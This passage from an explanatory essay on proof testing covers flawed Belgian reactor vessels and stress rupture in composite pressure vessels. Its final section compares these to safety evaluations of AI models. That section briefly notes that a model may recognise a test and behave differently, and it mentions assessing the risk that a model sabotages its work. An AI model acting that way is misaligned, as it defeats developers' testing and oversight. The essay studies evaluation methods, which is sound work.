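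Three more rounds of irradiation followed. The first confirmed the result and ruled out a fault in the test conditions. The last included KS02, a German reactor vessel flange that its maker had rejected in 1971 and that also contained hydrogen flakes. KS02 became only as brittle as the formula predicted. In VB395, steel between the flakes was as brittle as steel at their tips. FANC concluded that the flakes probably had not caused the extra embrittlement and that VB395 was an outlier, but nobody found the actual cause.

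As a precaution, Electrabel still added the extra embrittlement seen in VB395 to its formula for the Belgian vessels. With the new formula, the reference temperature after 40 years came to 115 °C for Doel 3 and 116 °C for Tihange 2. American rules, which Belgium applied to these reactors, require a special analysis of thermal shock only if the reference temperature exceeds 132 °C.

### Whether a flake could start to run

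ASME wrote Section XI's method for judging cracks found in service with isolated cracks in mind, not thousands of flaws close enough to affect one another. Electrabel therefore wrote its own rules for deciding which flakes to treat as a group. It drew a box around each flake or group and modelled the contents as the largest tilted disc that would fit in the box. ASME later adopted much of this method in a code case.

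Electrabel then compared each disc with the size that ASME would accept under the worst loads, including a cold shock. A flaw passed this first screening only if it was less than half the acceptable size. More than 99.75 per cent passed. Electrabel modelled the rest in more detail, and the worst one in Doel 3 was 32 per cent of the acceptable size.

For most flakes, K was so low that they would not run even in steel of the lowest toughness the code assumes, with the safety factor included. Their safety did not depend on the embrittlement formula, so the VB395 result changed the conclusion very little. Only 11 of the 18,000 flaws depended on the formula, and for those the reference temperature could rise by another 80 °C before they became unacceptable. Electrabel also calculated that fatigue would enlarge no flake by more than 3.2 per cent over the life of the vessels, and that the weakened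 wall would collapse only at more than 1.5 times the design pressure.

The pressure test could not reveal the flakes because of their orientation, which is also the main reason to think they were harmless. That argument depends on whether the inspectors measured the tilt correctly and whether the flakes were separate. Engineers cut up about 100 flakes in test blocks to check the ultrasonic readings. At the reactors, they used probes angled at 45 degrees to look for links between flakes and found no significant ones. A probe angled at 15 degrees found no flakes tilted more than 16 degrees, the largest tilt the procedure could reliably detect.

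Electrabel also pulled apart bars of VB395 that contained flakes tilted by 20 degrees. At room temperature, the bars stretched less than sound steel before breaking, but still by more than 5 per cent. They carried the load expected of the steel remaining around the flakes.

### The outside reviews

FANC asked nine specialists from seven countries to judge the embrittlement formula. In April 2015, eight of them had no major concerns. The ninth thought the steel with the most flakes might have been less tough than assumed from the start, because it also had the most impurities. The International Expert Review Board's *Doel 3* (2015) includes this objection as a minority concern. FANC partly shared the concern and at first rejected the formula. It accepted a revised version in July, after Electrabel added 10 °C for the effect of the impurities.

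FANC also commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States to repeat the fracture calculations with its own methods, and the laboratory reported its results in *ORNL Evaluation of Electrabel Safety Cases for Doel 3 / Tihange 2*. It applied the full ASME limit, where Electrabel had used half of it, and found four flaws that exceeded the limit, all in accidents where the reactor loses its cooling water. With credit for warm prestress, only one flaw still exceeded the limit, and it too was acceptable when the laboratory used a more realistic model. Oak Ridge found no mistakes and concluded that both vessels were sound with ample margin.

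Oak Ridge's calculations were a real check on the fracture mechanics, but FANC had left the ultrasonic inspection out of the review's scope. Oak Ridge therefore used Electrabel's map of the flaws, and an error in the map would have affected both sets of calculations. The Belgian inspection agency AIB-Vinçotte had reviewed the inspection method separately. Oak Ridge did not recalculate the fatigue growth or the collapse pressure, but judged Electrabel's figures reasonable. It had also done a different kind of work on the vessels for Electrabel in 2012 and 2013.

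Oak Ridge delivered its final report on 11 November 2015, and FANC's evaluation is dated the next day. FANC allowed both reactors to run until they were 40 years old, but required Electrabel to inspect the core shells again after the next operating cycle and then at least every three years.

### What the critics disputed

Professors Walter Bogaerts of Leuven and Digby Macdonald of Berkeley argued in early 2015 that the flakes could be growing. They thought hydrogen from the reactor water could pass into the steel and collect inside the flakes, where the rising pressure would force them open. FANC put the idea to four Belgian professors, who consulted three outside experts, two of them on Bogaerts's recommendation. They thought such growth unlikely but asked Electrabel for better calculations of the hydrogen pressure and of an emergency cooldown. After receiving these calculations, FANC ruled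 the mechanism out. Measurements had also found very little hydrogen left in flaked steel.

Greens/EFA's *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS* (2016), which INRAG (2018) credits to Ilse Tweer, challenged FANC's decision two months after it was made. It questioned Electrabel's claims that the flaws were "most likely" hydrogen flakes and had not grown in service. The manufacturing records lend some support to this doubt. If detectable flaws were missing from every final report, either the factory inspection failed badly or some of the flaws were smaller then.

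In 2015 Electrabel had little direct evidence that the flaws were not growing. It had reanalysed the recordings from 2012 and 2014 with the same thresholds and found that no flaw had changed. But the reactors had run for less than a year in between, and Bel V, FANC's technical subsidiary, did not accept the comparison as experimental proof in its evaluation, *Quasi-laminar flaw indications* (2015).

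The inspections after the next operating cycle gave FANC a better answer. Nuclear Engineering International reported that they again found additional flaws at both reactors, which FANC attributed to changes in the inspection conditions. FANC said it could explain each additional flaw scientifically or match it to a signal in an earlier recording, so no flakes had formed or grown. A signal in an old recording is good evidence that a flaw is not new, but it is weaker evidence about small changes in size, because measurements of those changes depend on the inspectors' method.

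The other dispute was over the test material. The makers had taken the specimens from the Belgian vessels well away from the flaked zones, so none contained flakes. In 2013 Electrabel had relied on VB395 as representative of the flaking in the vessels. When VB395 did badly under irradiation, Electrabel called it an outlier. Bel V thought the vessels probably did not share its weakness, but said this had not been soundly demonstrated, especially for the shells with the most flakes. FANC answered that the formula assumed the weakness anyway, though this covers only vessels no more sensitive to irradiation than VB395.

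Doel 3 shut down permanently in September 2022 and Tihange 2 at the end of January 2023, under a 2003 law phasing out nuclear power. Neither vessel had failed. In 2013, FANC had ruled out cutting samples from the shells because the vessels were to return to service. That reason no longer applies, and samples could show where the flaws came from and how brittle the steel around them had become.

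## Composite overwrapped vessels and failure under steady load

A steel vessel usually breaks from a single crack, so engineers can work out how deep that crack could have been when the vessel passed its test. A composite overwrapped pressure vessel (COPV) has a thin liner, usually of metal, inside a thick wrapping of fibre and resin. The load is spread over very many fibres, and the wrapping can fail after hours or decades at constant pressure, which is called stress rupture, without any crack an inspector could have measured.

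Spacecraft builders accept the risk because these vessels are light. Each Space Shuttle orbiter carried up to 24 of them, wrapped in Kevlar, a strong polymer fibre, to hold helium and nitrogen at up to 34 MPa. They saved 341 kg compared with all-metal tanks, according to Kezirian, Johnson and Phoenix in *Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels (COPV)*.

### How the fibres carry the load

The liner keeps the gas in, and the fibres carry most of the load. The Shuttle's spherical tanks had a titanium liner 2.6 mm thick under about 19 mm of Kevlar and epoxy resin, and the liner carried 20 to 30 per cent of the load. Before a vessel enters service, the maker pressurises it until the liner yields, a step called autofrettage. When the pressure drops, the wrapping squeezes the stretched liner into compression, which lowers the tension the liner will carry in service. For the Shuttle tanks, this first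 cycle was also the proof test.

Fibres vary in strength along their length, and the weakest spots, which are scattered through the wrapping, break first. The resin passes the load from a broken fibre to its neighbours, so one break does little harm, but the neighbours now carry more load and some break later. The vessel bursts when the breaks in one region overload the fibres that remain there.

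Even at constant pressure, the load on the fibres can rise over time, or their strength can fall. In a carbon-fibre vessel, the resin slowly relaxes and passes its share of the load to the fibres. Parker and Prosser (2026) calculate in *Mechanics Leading to Stress Rupture Failure* that the resin carries only about 1.3 per cent of the load in a typical carbon composite with all its fibres in one direction. Even if the resin relaxed completely, the stress in the fibres would rise by only about that much. Kevlar fibres also weaken with time because heat gradually breaks their polymer chains.

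### The standard model

Engineers cannot calculate a largest surviving flaw for such a material, so they estimate the chance of survival instead. Murthy, Gyekenyesi and colleagues, in *Reliability Considerations for Composite Overwrapped Pressure Vessels on Spacecraft*, describe the usual model, which gives the chance R that a vessel survives for a time t at constant pressure:

R = exp{−[(t/t_ref) × s^ρ]^β}

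Here s is the stress ratio, the fibre stress in service divided by the fibre stress at which the vessel bursts. The reference time t_ref and the exponents ρ and β come from tests. The longer a vessel has been under pressure, the more likely it is to burst in the next hour if β, the Weibull shape parameter, is above 1, and the less likely if β is below 1.

*Bayes Analysis and Reliability Implications of Stress-Rupture Testing a Kevlar/Epoxy COPV* (Phoenix, Kezirian and Murthy, 2009) gives a ρ of 24, a t_ref of 1.43 hours and a β of 1.625 for Kevlar vessels. The characteristic life in the table, the time by which 63 per cent of vessels would have burst, is t_ref divided by s^ρ.

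| Stress ratio | Characteristic life | Chance of bursting within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13 days | Almost certain |
| 0.667 | 2.7 years | 18% |
| 0.6 | 34 years | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 2,700 years | About 1 in 390,000 |

Because ρ is so large, a small error in the stress ratio affects the vessel's life more than almost anything else. If the fibres are 10 per cent weaker than the designer believes, the life is about one-twelfth of the predicted value. A similar error in the service stress only halved the steel vessel's fatigue life.

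### What a proof test does in this model

Suppose a Kevlar version of the example vessel has the same design pressure of 8 MPa and a normal burst pressure of 12 MPa. If the liner's share of the load is ignored, the stress ratio in service is 0.667. About 0.57 per cent of sound vessels would burst in their first 1,000 hours at design pressure.

In a batch of 1,000, ten vessels have badly made wrapping and a burst pressure of 9 MPa. Their characteristic life at 8 MPa is about a day, so all ten would fail early in service. Another 5.6 failures are expected among the 990 sound vessels, for a total of 15.6.

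A proof test at 10 MPa removes the ten weak vessels, but it also ages the others. The model adds up the damage done at each pressure, much as engineers add up fatigue damage. One minute at 1.25 times the design pressure counts as 1.25²⁴, or 212, minutes at the design pressure. A five-minute test therefore uses up about 18 hours of life. The chance that a vessel which survived the test also survives a further time t is

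R = exp{−[((t + t_p)/T)^β − (t_p/T)^β]}

where T is the characteristic life at design pressure and t_p is the 18 hours already used. The formula gives 5.8 failures among the sound vessels in the next 1,000 hours instead of 5.6. The test has prevented ten failures and added about 0.2. If the testers held the pressure for an hour, it would use up 212 hours of life, and 7.2 of the sound vessels would fail in the next 1,000 hours.

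Passing the test shows less about an individual vessel. One that would have burst just above 10 MPa passes, but its stress ratio in service is 0.8, so its characteristic life is 13 days and it has about a 3 per cent chance of bursting on its first day. The formula gives no minimum life, whereas the crack calculation for steel does if its assumptions hold. The formula is also less reliable at loads close to the burst strength, where Murthy and colleagues add a second term with a much higher exponent.

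### The Livermore tests and the Shuttle

Most of the evidence on Kevlar comes from long-running tests of resin-soaked strands and small vessels by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Stress-rupture life of Kevlar/epoxy spherical pressure vessels* analyzed both the strand and vessel data and found that the failure rate changed with time at low stress, which rules out a constant-rate model.

NASA did not originally consider stress rupture a credible failure for the Shuttle's tanks. It certified them for ten years and 100 missions, mainly by cycling test tanks to check the liners. After the loss of the orbiter Columbia in 2003, engineers reexamined the question using newly declassified Livermore data. In 2005 they estimated that the chance of a catastrophic burst over the flights up to Columbia's last had been one in five. No tank had burst in flight, which was the most likely outcome even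 at those odds.

Part of the problem was the stress ratio, which depends on the strength of the fibre. Larger vessels tend to have weaker fibre because they have more places for a weak spot. The Shuttle's 40-inch (1 m) tanks were weaker than even this effect predicted. One burst at 55.2 MPa in 1978 and another at 52.9 MPa in 2006. Kezirian and colleagues report that the fibre strength predicted from smaller tanks was 26 per cent higher than the strength measured in the second tank. Using the predicted strength would have made the calculated life 242 times as long.

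During the original proof tests, technicians had recorded how much each tank's volume grew permanently when it was first pressurised, and the growth varied by a factor of two between tanks. A large increase suggested that the wrapping had compacted, leaving the fibres next to the liner under more stress than the outer ones. The tank that burst in 2006 had grown by 5.5 litres, compared with 4.2 litres for the stronger one. Both had passed the test, but Kezirian and colleagues could use the growth to estimate a separate stress ratio for every tank in the fleet.

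The Livermore data also had faults. The laboratory had made 30 vessels from each of eight spools of Kevlar, and the spools differed in strength. In one spool, a manufacturing error had given half the fibres twice the normal cross-section. The temperature of the test site varied with the seasons, and staff topped up vessels whose pressure had dropped in the cold. When the vessels warmed up again, the pressure rose too high and stretched the fibres further. Correcting for this raised the exponent ρ from 20.5 to about 24.

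Every correction to the data made the Shuttle's tanks look safer, and the engineers needed the corrections to justify flying. This does not make the corrections wrong, since each had a physical explanation. But people looking for reasons to fly may search harder for errors that overstate the risk than for ones that understate it.

NASA also reduced the real risk. It replaced the two highest-risk tanks. Crews filled tanks in two stages so the gas could cool, and started filling five days before launch instead of up to twelve. On most flights they also lowered the pressure in one set of helium tanks by 9 per cent. With these changes and the new model, the estimated chance of completing the remaining flights without a burst was 99.8 per cent.

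That estimate still depended on two uncertain numbers. Engineers had two candidate values for the stress ratio of one tank, serial number 007, and two for β. The tank had already spent the equivalent of 3,465 hours at full pressure. The conditional formula gives these chances of a burst during one more mission of 105 hours:

| Stress ratio | β = 1.625 | β = 2.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.653 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 5,100 |
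| 0.599 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 820,000 |

The most pessimistic figure is almost 800 times the most optimistic, although both are consistent with the tank's record. To narrow the range, NASA removed tank 007 from the orbiter Atlantis and held it at its maximum operating pressure, first at 54 °C and later at 71 °C. By the pessimistic estimate, the heat made the tank age about 40 times as fast as in service. Phoenix and colleagues began by treating the two stress ratios as equally likely. As the tank continued to survive, the probability of the lower ratio rose to 95 per cent, so survival for that long was 19 times as likely under the lower ratio as under the higher one. The predicted chance of failure in future missions fell about tenfold.

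The test gave almost no information about β, which describes how much lifetimes vary from vessel to vessel. Phoenix and colleagues calculated that it would take at least six identical vessels to determine β with as much certainty as one vessel had determined the stress ratio. The tank lasted 10 to 100 times as long as the initial estimates, and NASA kept flying the existing tanks.

### Carbon fibre

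Newer vessels mostly use carbon fibre. In tests, more carbon specimens fail soon after reaching the holding pressure than later, so β is below 1. A carbon vessel that has survived a period under pressure is therefore less likely to burst in the next hour than a new one. If the standard model holds, a proof test would improve the survivors' prospects, whereas it slightly worsens them for Kevlar vessels.

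Some engineers doubted that carbon vessels benefit from proof testing, because the test might break fibres and weaken the vessels that survive. *Composite Stress Rupture* proposes a model in which strength decays over time and proof loading causes some of the decay, although most of the decay occurs late in a vessel's life.

*Proof Test Screening as a Mitigation Against Stress Rupture Failure* (Parker and Prosser, 2026) reports NASA's tests of the concern on strands and small vessels. The researchers loaded 730 carbon strands to between 1.6 and 1.8 times the estimated working load. During loading, 22 strands broke, and another 48 broke during the week-long hold. The researchers then broke 155 of the 660 survivors and found no difference in strength between them and 85 strands that had not been through a hold.

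They also made about 200 vessels of 7.5 litres and held many of them at 1.33 to 1.6 times the operating pressure, some for about four and a half years. The 44 survivors that they later burst were as strong as 66 vessels without the extra hold. A mishap at the test site cut the hold to 15 hours for 65 of the 74 vessels at the highest pressure. All the vessels had been through autofrettage and an ordinary proof test before the comparison began, so only the strands show the effect of a first high load. Each specimen can be burst only once, so the tests had to compare groups, which could miss a small loss of strength.

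The strands and vessels also differed in how their data were distributed. A Weibull distribution fitted the strand data best and a lognormal distribution fitted the vessel data best, and the two gave very different estimates of reliability. This weakens the case for testing cheap strands in place of vessels. Driscoll (2024), in *Advances in Stress Rupture Modeling*, also reported that the strand data contradict accepted theories of stress rupture.

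Another problem with accelerated tests is that carbon vessels almost never fail at operating pressure, so researchers have to test well above the proof pressure to see failures and then extrapolate a long way down. Parker and Prosser propose measuring how far the vessel stretches instead. Technicians record the strain at the proof pressure, then hold the vessel at operating pressure and extrapolate its slow stretching to the end of its life. If the predicted final strain is well below the proof strain, the fibres should never carry more load than they have already survived.

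Seventeen small vessels were held under high pressure for 1,385 hours. The extrapolated increase in their stretch over ten years averaged 3.3 per cent, with an upper bound of 5.4 per cent. A proof test at 1.25 times the operating pressure stretches the vessel about 25 per cent more than operating pressure does, which is more than four times that upper bound. By this reasoning, a vessel of that design would have to be loaded to about 97 per cent of its strength before it could fail by stress rupture.

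This gives composites almost the same kind of guarantee that crack calculations give for steel. But it extrapolates from 58 days to ten years. The recommended strain gauges also sit on the outer layer, while the Shuttle tanks had their highest stress next to the liner. The argument assumes that the fibre does not creep, so it does not apply to Kevlar. It also covers only conditions like those of the test, so later heat, radiation or damage could make it invalid.

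### What the standards require besides the proof test

The main American standard, S-081B from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), requires a proof test at 1.25 to 1.5 times the maximum expected operating pressure. As with metal spacecraft vessels, the maker must also show that the liner would last four service lives with the smallest crack that inspectors can reliably find, because passing the proof test does not show whether the liner will last.

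Goyal, Rome and colleagues write in *Best Practices, Lessons Learned, and Examples on the Application of Damage Tolerance* that the maker cannot use the proof test to justify assuming a smaller starting crack. In a wall as thin as most liners, the test would rule out few dangerous cracks. Calculating crack growth is also risky when the liner is thin. If inspectors can reliably find only cracks at least 0.64 mm deep in a liner 0.89 mm thick, a crack of that depth leaves just 0.25 mm of metal. That strip may yield or be only a few grains thick, and the crack can then grow faster than the usual formulas predict. If the whole liner yields in each pressure cycle, the standard requires tests on vessels or samples.

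Leak-before-burst does not protect against stress rupture in the fibres, and even for the liner it can be hard to prove. Goyal and colleagues describe a vessel with long, shallow cracks in its liner that failed in a water pressure test. The liner broke all at once, but the wrapping held. The wrapping might have failed too if the vessel had been filled with gas, which stores far more energy.

Engineers have relied on reliability estimates from accelerated tests of the fibres, and Parker and Prosser write that no defined level of reliability exists for accepting a vessel. ECSS, the European standards body for space, did not add a definition of stress rupture to its standard until the October 2025 revision, where it also cautions that experience in space with vessels that have non-metallic liners is limited (ECSS, 2025).

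### The Starship vessel and the Titan hull

Parker and Prosser know of composite vessels that failed in working spacecraft with catastrophic results, but of none where stress rupture was the only documented cause. Damage can also weaken a vessel after a proof test.

On 18 June 2025, a Starship upper stage exploded on a test stand in Texas as SpaceX prepared to fire its engines. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote that preliminary data suggested a nitrogen COPV in the payload bay had failed below its proof pressure. He added that, if confirmed, it would be the first such failure for this design. In August, SpaceX said the most probable cause was damage to the vessel that inspectors either could not detect or had not screened for well enough.

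If the vessel had passed a valid proof test, it was strong enough on that day and lost strength afterwards. A knock during installation could do this, since a blow can break fibres inside the wrapping and leave little trace on the surface. SpaceX did not say in its account when the damage occurred. The company said it would run the vessels at lower pressure, change its acceptance criteria, and use a new inspection method for internal damage. It would also fit covers to protect the vessels during assembly, and repeat inspections and proof tests before loading propellant. A later proof test leaves less time for damage before flight, and if a vessel fails the test, there is no propellant on board.

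The sea pressed on the carbon-fibre hull of the submersible Titan from outside, squeezing its fibres instead of stretching them. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. In October 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that layers of the hull had separated on its 80th dive, in 2022. The hull survived further dives before it failed on the 88th. The NTSB also found that the operator, OceanGate, had wrongly analysed data from sensors on the hull and did not realise that it needed to take Titan out of service. Surviving a dive showed only that the hull had been strong enough for that dive, and the damage reduced its strength for later ones.

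## What carries over to assessments of AI systems

Developers of advanced AI models also run acceptance tests before release. They check whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example by showing someone with little training how to make a biological weapon. They set a threshold for each dangerous capability and can release a model with ordinary safeguards if it falls well below every threshold. As with a proof test, the result describes the model at the time of testing, so the developer has to decide how long to rely on it.

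Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out one version of this procedure in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy required testers to identify the most likely routes to catastrophic harm and then test whether the model had the skills those routes require. The nearest equivalent of test pressure is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing effort and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The testers had to use versions of the model without the safety training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, since an attacker might get around the refusals or steal the model.

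### How a model can become more capable after its test

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its answers. Developers normally freeze the weights before they test and release a model, so nothing in them grows as a crack does. But the whole system can do things it could not do in the test once users find better prompts, connect the model to other software, fine-tune it or spend more computing on each task.

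Extra computing alone can greatly increase the chance of getting a correct answer. Suppose a model solves a task in one attempt out of ten. A user who can recognise a correct answer will get one 65 per cent of the time with ten independent attempts, and 96 per cent of the time with thirty.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues measured this kind of growth in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025). They simulated an attacker with only eight hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. Without outside help, they raised an AI agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting score. A test of the original agent would have understated what an attacker could soon get it to do.

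Some systems' weights may change during deployment. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that adjusts its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It could learn how to exploit software flaws from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. If most users who object to a refusal turn out to be legitimate, it could also learn to refuse less often. New training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, including its safety training. Such changes are closer to embrittlement than to crack growth, because the material itself changes after the test.

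Testing such a model continuously would cause another problem, since it would learn from the tests too and might simply get better at passing them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that developers measure how far a model has drifted from the version they tested and retest it when the drift passes a set limit. It also wants evaluators to state how long their results remain valid. None of these methods is mature. As of January 2026, the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale.

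### How long a buffer lasts

Suppose testers can express a capability as a number, and the threshold is B times the level they measured. If the capability doubles every T months, the model reaches the threshold after

t = T × log₂(B)

A fourfold buffer is two doublings, so it lasts eight months if capability doubles every four months.

| Buffer | Doubling every 4 months | Every 8 months | Every 12 months |
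|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 6 times | 10 months | 21 months | 31 months |
| 16 times | 16 months | 32 months | 48 months |

Weak elicitation shortens these times. If the testers brought out only half of what the model could do, a fourfold buffer is really twofold and lasts four months instead of eight. If they brought out only a quarter, there is no buffer left. A developer could add a life factor, as engineers do for vessels. With tests every six months and a life factor of 2, the buffer has to last a year, which requires an eightfold buffer at the four-month doubling rate. A life factor of 4 would require a 64-fold buffer.

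The four-month rate is an assumption, and published doubling times are a poor guide to it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that successive models can complete. The trend across these models includes gains from larger training runs and new weights, which a model already in use does not receive. A released model may therefore improve much more slowly than the trend. It may also improve in jumps, whenever someone finds a better way to use it.

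Nobody has established an equivalent of the Paris law of crack growth for a released AI model. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic used calendar time to track improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation because it had no better measure of their effect, and it asked its staff only for informal forecasts.

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic tried to use a fixed buffer of a sixfold increase in effective compute. That is the improvement a model would gain from six times as much computing during training, whatever the improvement's actual source. In a review of the policy's first year, available on its website (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. Its methods could not predict buffers with confidence, so it relied on rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with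 scale.

A steady doubling time cannot describe a sudden jump in capabilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as one limitation of its analysis.

### When developers test again

Under its first policy, Anthropic tested again after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after three months. If a model had the full sixfold buffer at one test, a fourfold increase would leave a factor of 1.5 at the next. In October 2024 the company lengthened the interval to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It had found that teams tested less thoroughly when they had to test so often. According to Anthropic, the last round under the old rule finished three days late, and the extra time produced better elicitation.

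The fourfold trigger and the six-month limit are roughly consistent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example of normal progress in which computing increases threefold and algorithms improve threefold, multiplying effective compute by nine. If that takes a year, new models reach the fourfold trigger after about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit usually comes first. But the limit applied only when staff checked it, and Anthropic promised to check "routinely" without setting a schedule.

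Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and replaced both triggers with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, requires each report to cover every model the company has released to the public and some it uses only internally. The information may be up to 30 days old when the report appears. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

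Only a new or newly assessed model triggers these extra analyses. If someone finds a much better way to use a model that is already public, the policy does not require an analysis before the next Risk Report, which could be up to six months away. The triggers also depend on Anthropic noticing the change. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says the company acknowledged in a stock market filing that it had not always recognised at once when its model development sped up.

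Microsoft also reassesses its most advanced models at least every six months, to take account of better fine-tuning and tools. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must update their safety report when a model's capabilities or uses change materially, for instance because it gains new tools or is run with more computing power. For their most capable models on the market, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

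The Code's triggers work like the rule that a weld repair or a change of contents ends a vessel's test interval. Unlike Anthropic's triggers for extra analyses, they cover changes around an existing model. They still depend on the developer learning of the change, and a developer may not know what users have built.

Six months is a round number, like the intervals for scuba cylinders. With a four-month doubling time, a model that starts a factor of four below the threshold would still be a factor of 1.4 below it at the next test. A model that starts only a factor of two below would cross the threshold two months before that test. A fixed interval is therefore short enough only for models that start far enough below the threshold.

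### Why a passed test sets no ceiling

Surviving a proof test puts an upper limit on the size of a vessel's flaws, whereas an AI assessment puts a lower limit on a model's capabilities. A model that completes a dangerous task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the testers' methods did not get it to succeed. OpenAI says in its safety framework that it treats one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

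In a proof test, a pressure gauge lets testers measure how far the test load exceeds the service load, and the pressure stresses every lengthwise crack, including those nobody knows about. Testers trying to elicit behaviour from an AI model have no comparable measure, so they cannot show that they tried 30 per cent harder than any later user will. They also leave the model's response to any prompt they never thought of untested, much as the test pressure hardly loaded the flakes in the Belgian reactors.

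Anthropic's first policy mentioned using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation. In 2024 the company replaced this with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from attackers, explaining that specific methods can go out of date as research advances. Matching attackers is a more sensible aim than a fixed percentage, but it requires guessing what they will be able to do.

Testers can also overlook well-known ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic found that some of its 2024 evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It still thought there was a low risk that the evaluations had substantially understated the model's abilities. Unlike a steel vessel, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

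### What a clean result can certify

Testers often give a model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answer, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. The arithmetic is the same as in NASA's 29-out-of-29 test of inspectors.

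This is an upper limit, but it applies to how often the model gives harmful answers to those prompts. It does not limit what the model could do with better elicitation. For rare harms, it is also too loose to be useful:

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts produce none | Prompts needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | About 3,000 |
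| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | About 300,000 |

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical maximum and asks whether a clean result can distinguish a given rate from one half as high. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds that it, rather than the lower rate, is the true one. The largest of the study's eight test sets had 2,100 prompts. Nobody knows the true rates for catastrophic harms, so Kaur does not claim that any particular category falls below the 1 in 72,000 limit.

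Real test sets also contain less evidence than their size suggests, because many prompts are variations on the same template. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten and the answers within each group have a correlation of just 0.1, the set provides about as much evidence as 274 independent prompts. The prompts may also not resemble real use. Kaur compared two well-known test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the test sets might still resemble real attacks.

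A skilled attempt to make a model misbehave can provide much stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose the attempt would succeed 90 per cent of the time against a dangerous model and 10 per cent of the time against an acceptable one. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, for example from 1:4 to 1:36. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean answers to give as much evidence about a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. But if the attempt would also succeed against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure lowers the odds only from 1:4 to 1:6.

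Testers can measure how often a campaign succeeds against a dangerous model by running it on a model known to have the capability. This corresponds to a probability-of-detection trial for inspectors. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the success rate, and without it nobody can tell how much a failed campaign means. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last answer, has run only one trial, and counting the prompts as a hundred trials would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

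### Deciding for a limited time

To make a sound decision, a developer needs good reason to think that nobody will get the model across a threshold before the next assessment, but it doesn't need a permanent ceiling on what the model can do. Suppose a model reaches one sixteenth of a threshold under strong elicitation. Even if the testers missed half of its capability, an eightfold buffer remains, which would last a year if capability doubled every four months. Testers can check how well their elicitation works on a reference model that has the capability, and the developer can shorten the interval between assessments if new methods appear sooner than expected.

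Anthropic's 2025 policy required roughly this kind of judgement. Its testers had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available methods improved surprisingly fast. If they could not, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. Safety therefore had to be demonstrated, as it does for a vessel whose calculated surviving flaw is larger than its critical flaw.

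The reasoning works best when the buffer is wide, and for some capabilities it no longer is. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, defined as fully doing the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But Anthropic said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. As such risks become harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to rely less on showing what a model cannot do and more on restricting its access, monitoring its behaviour and gathering evidence that it does not tend to deceive people.
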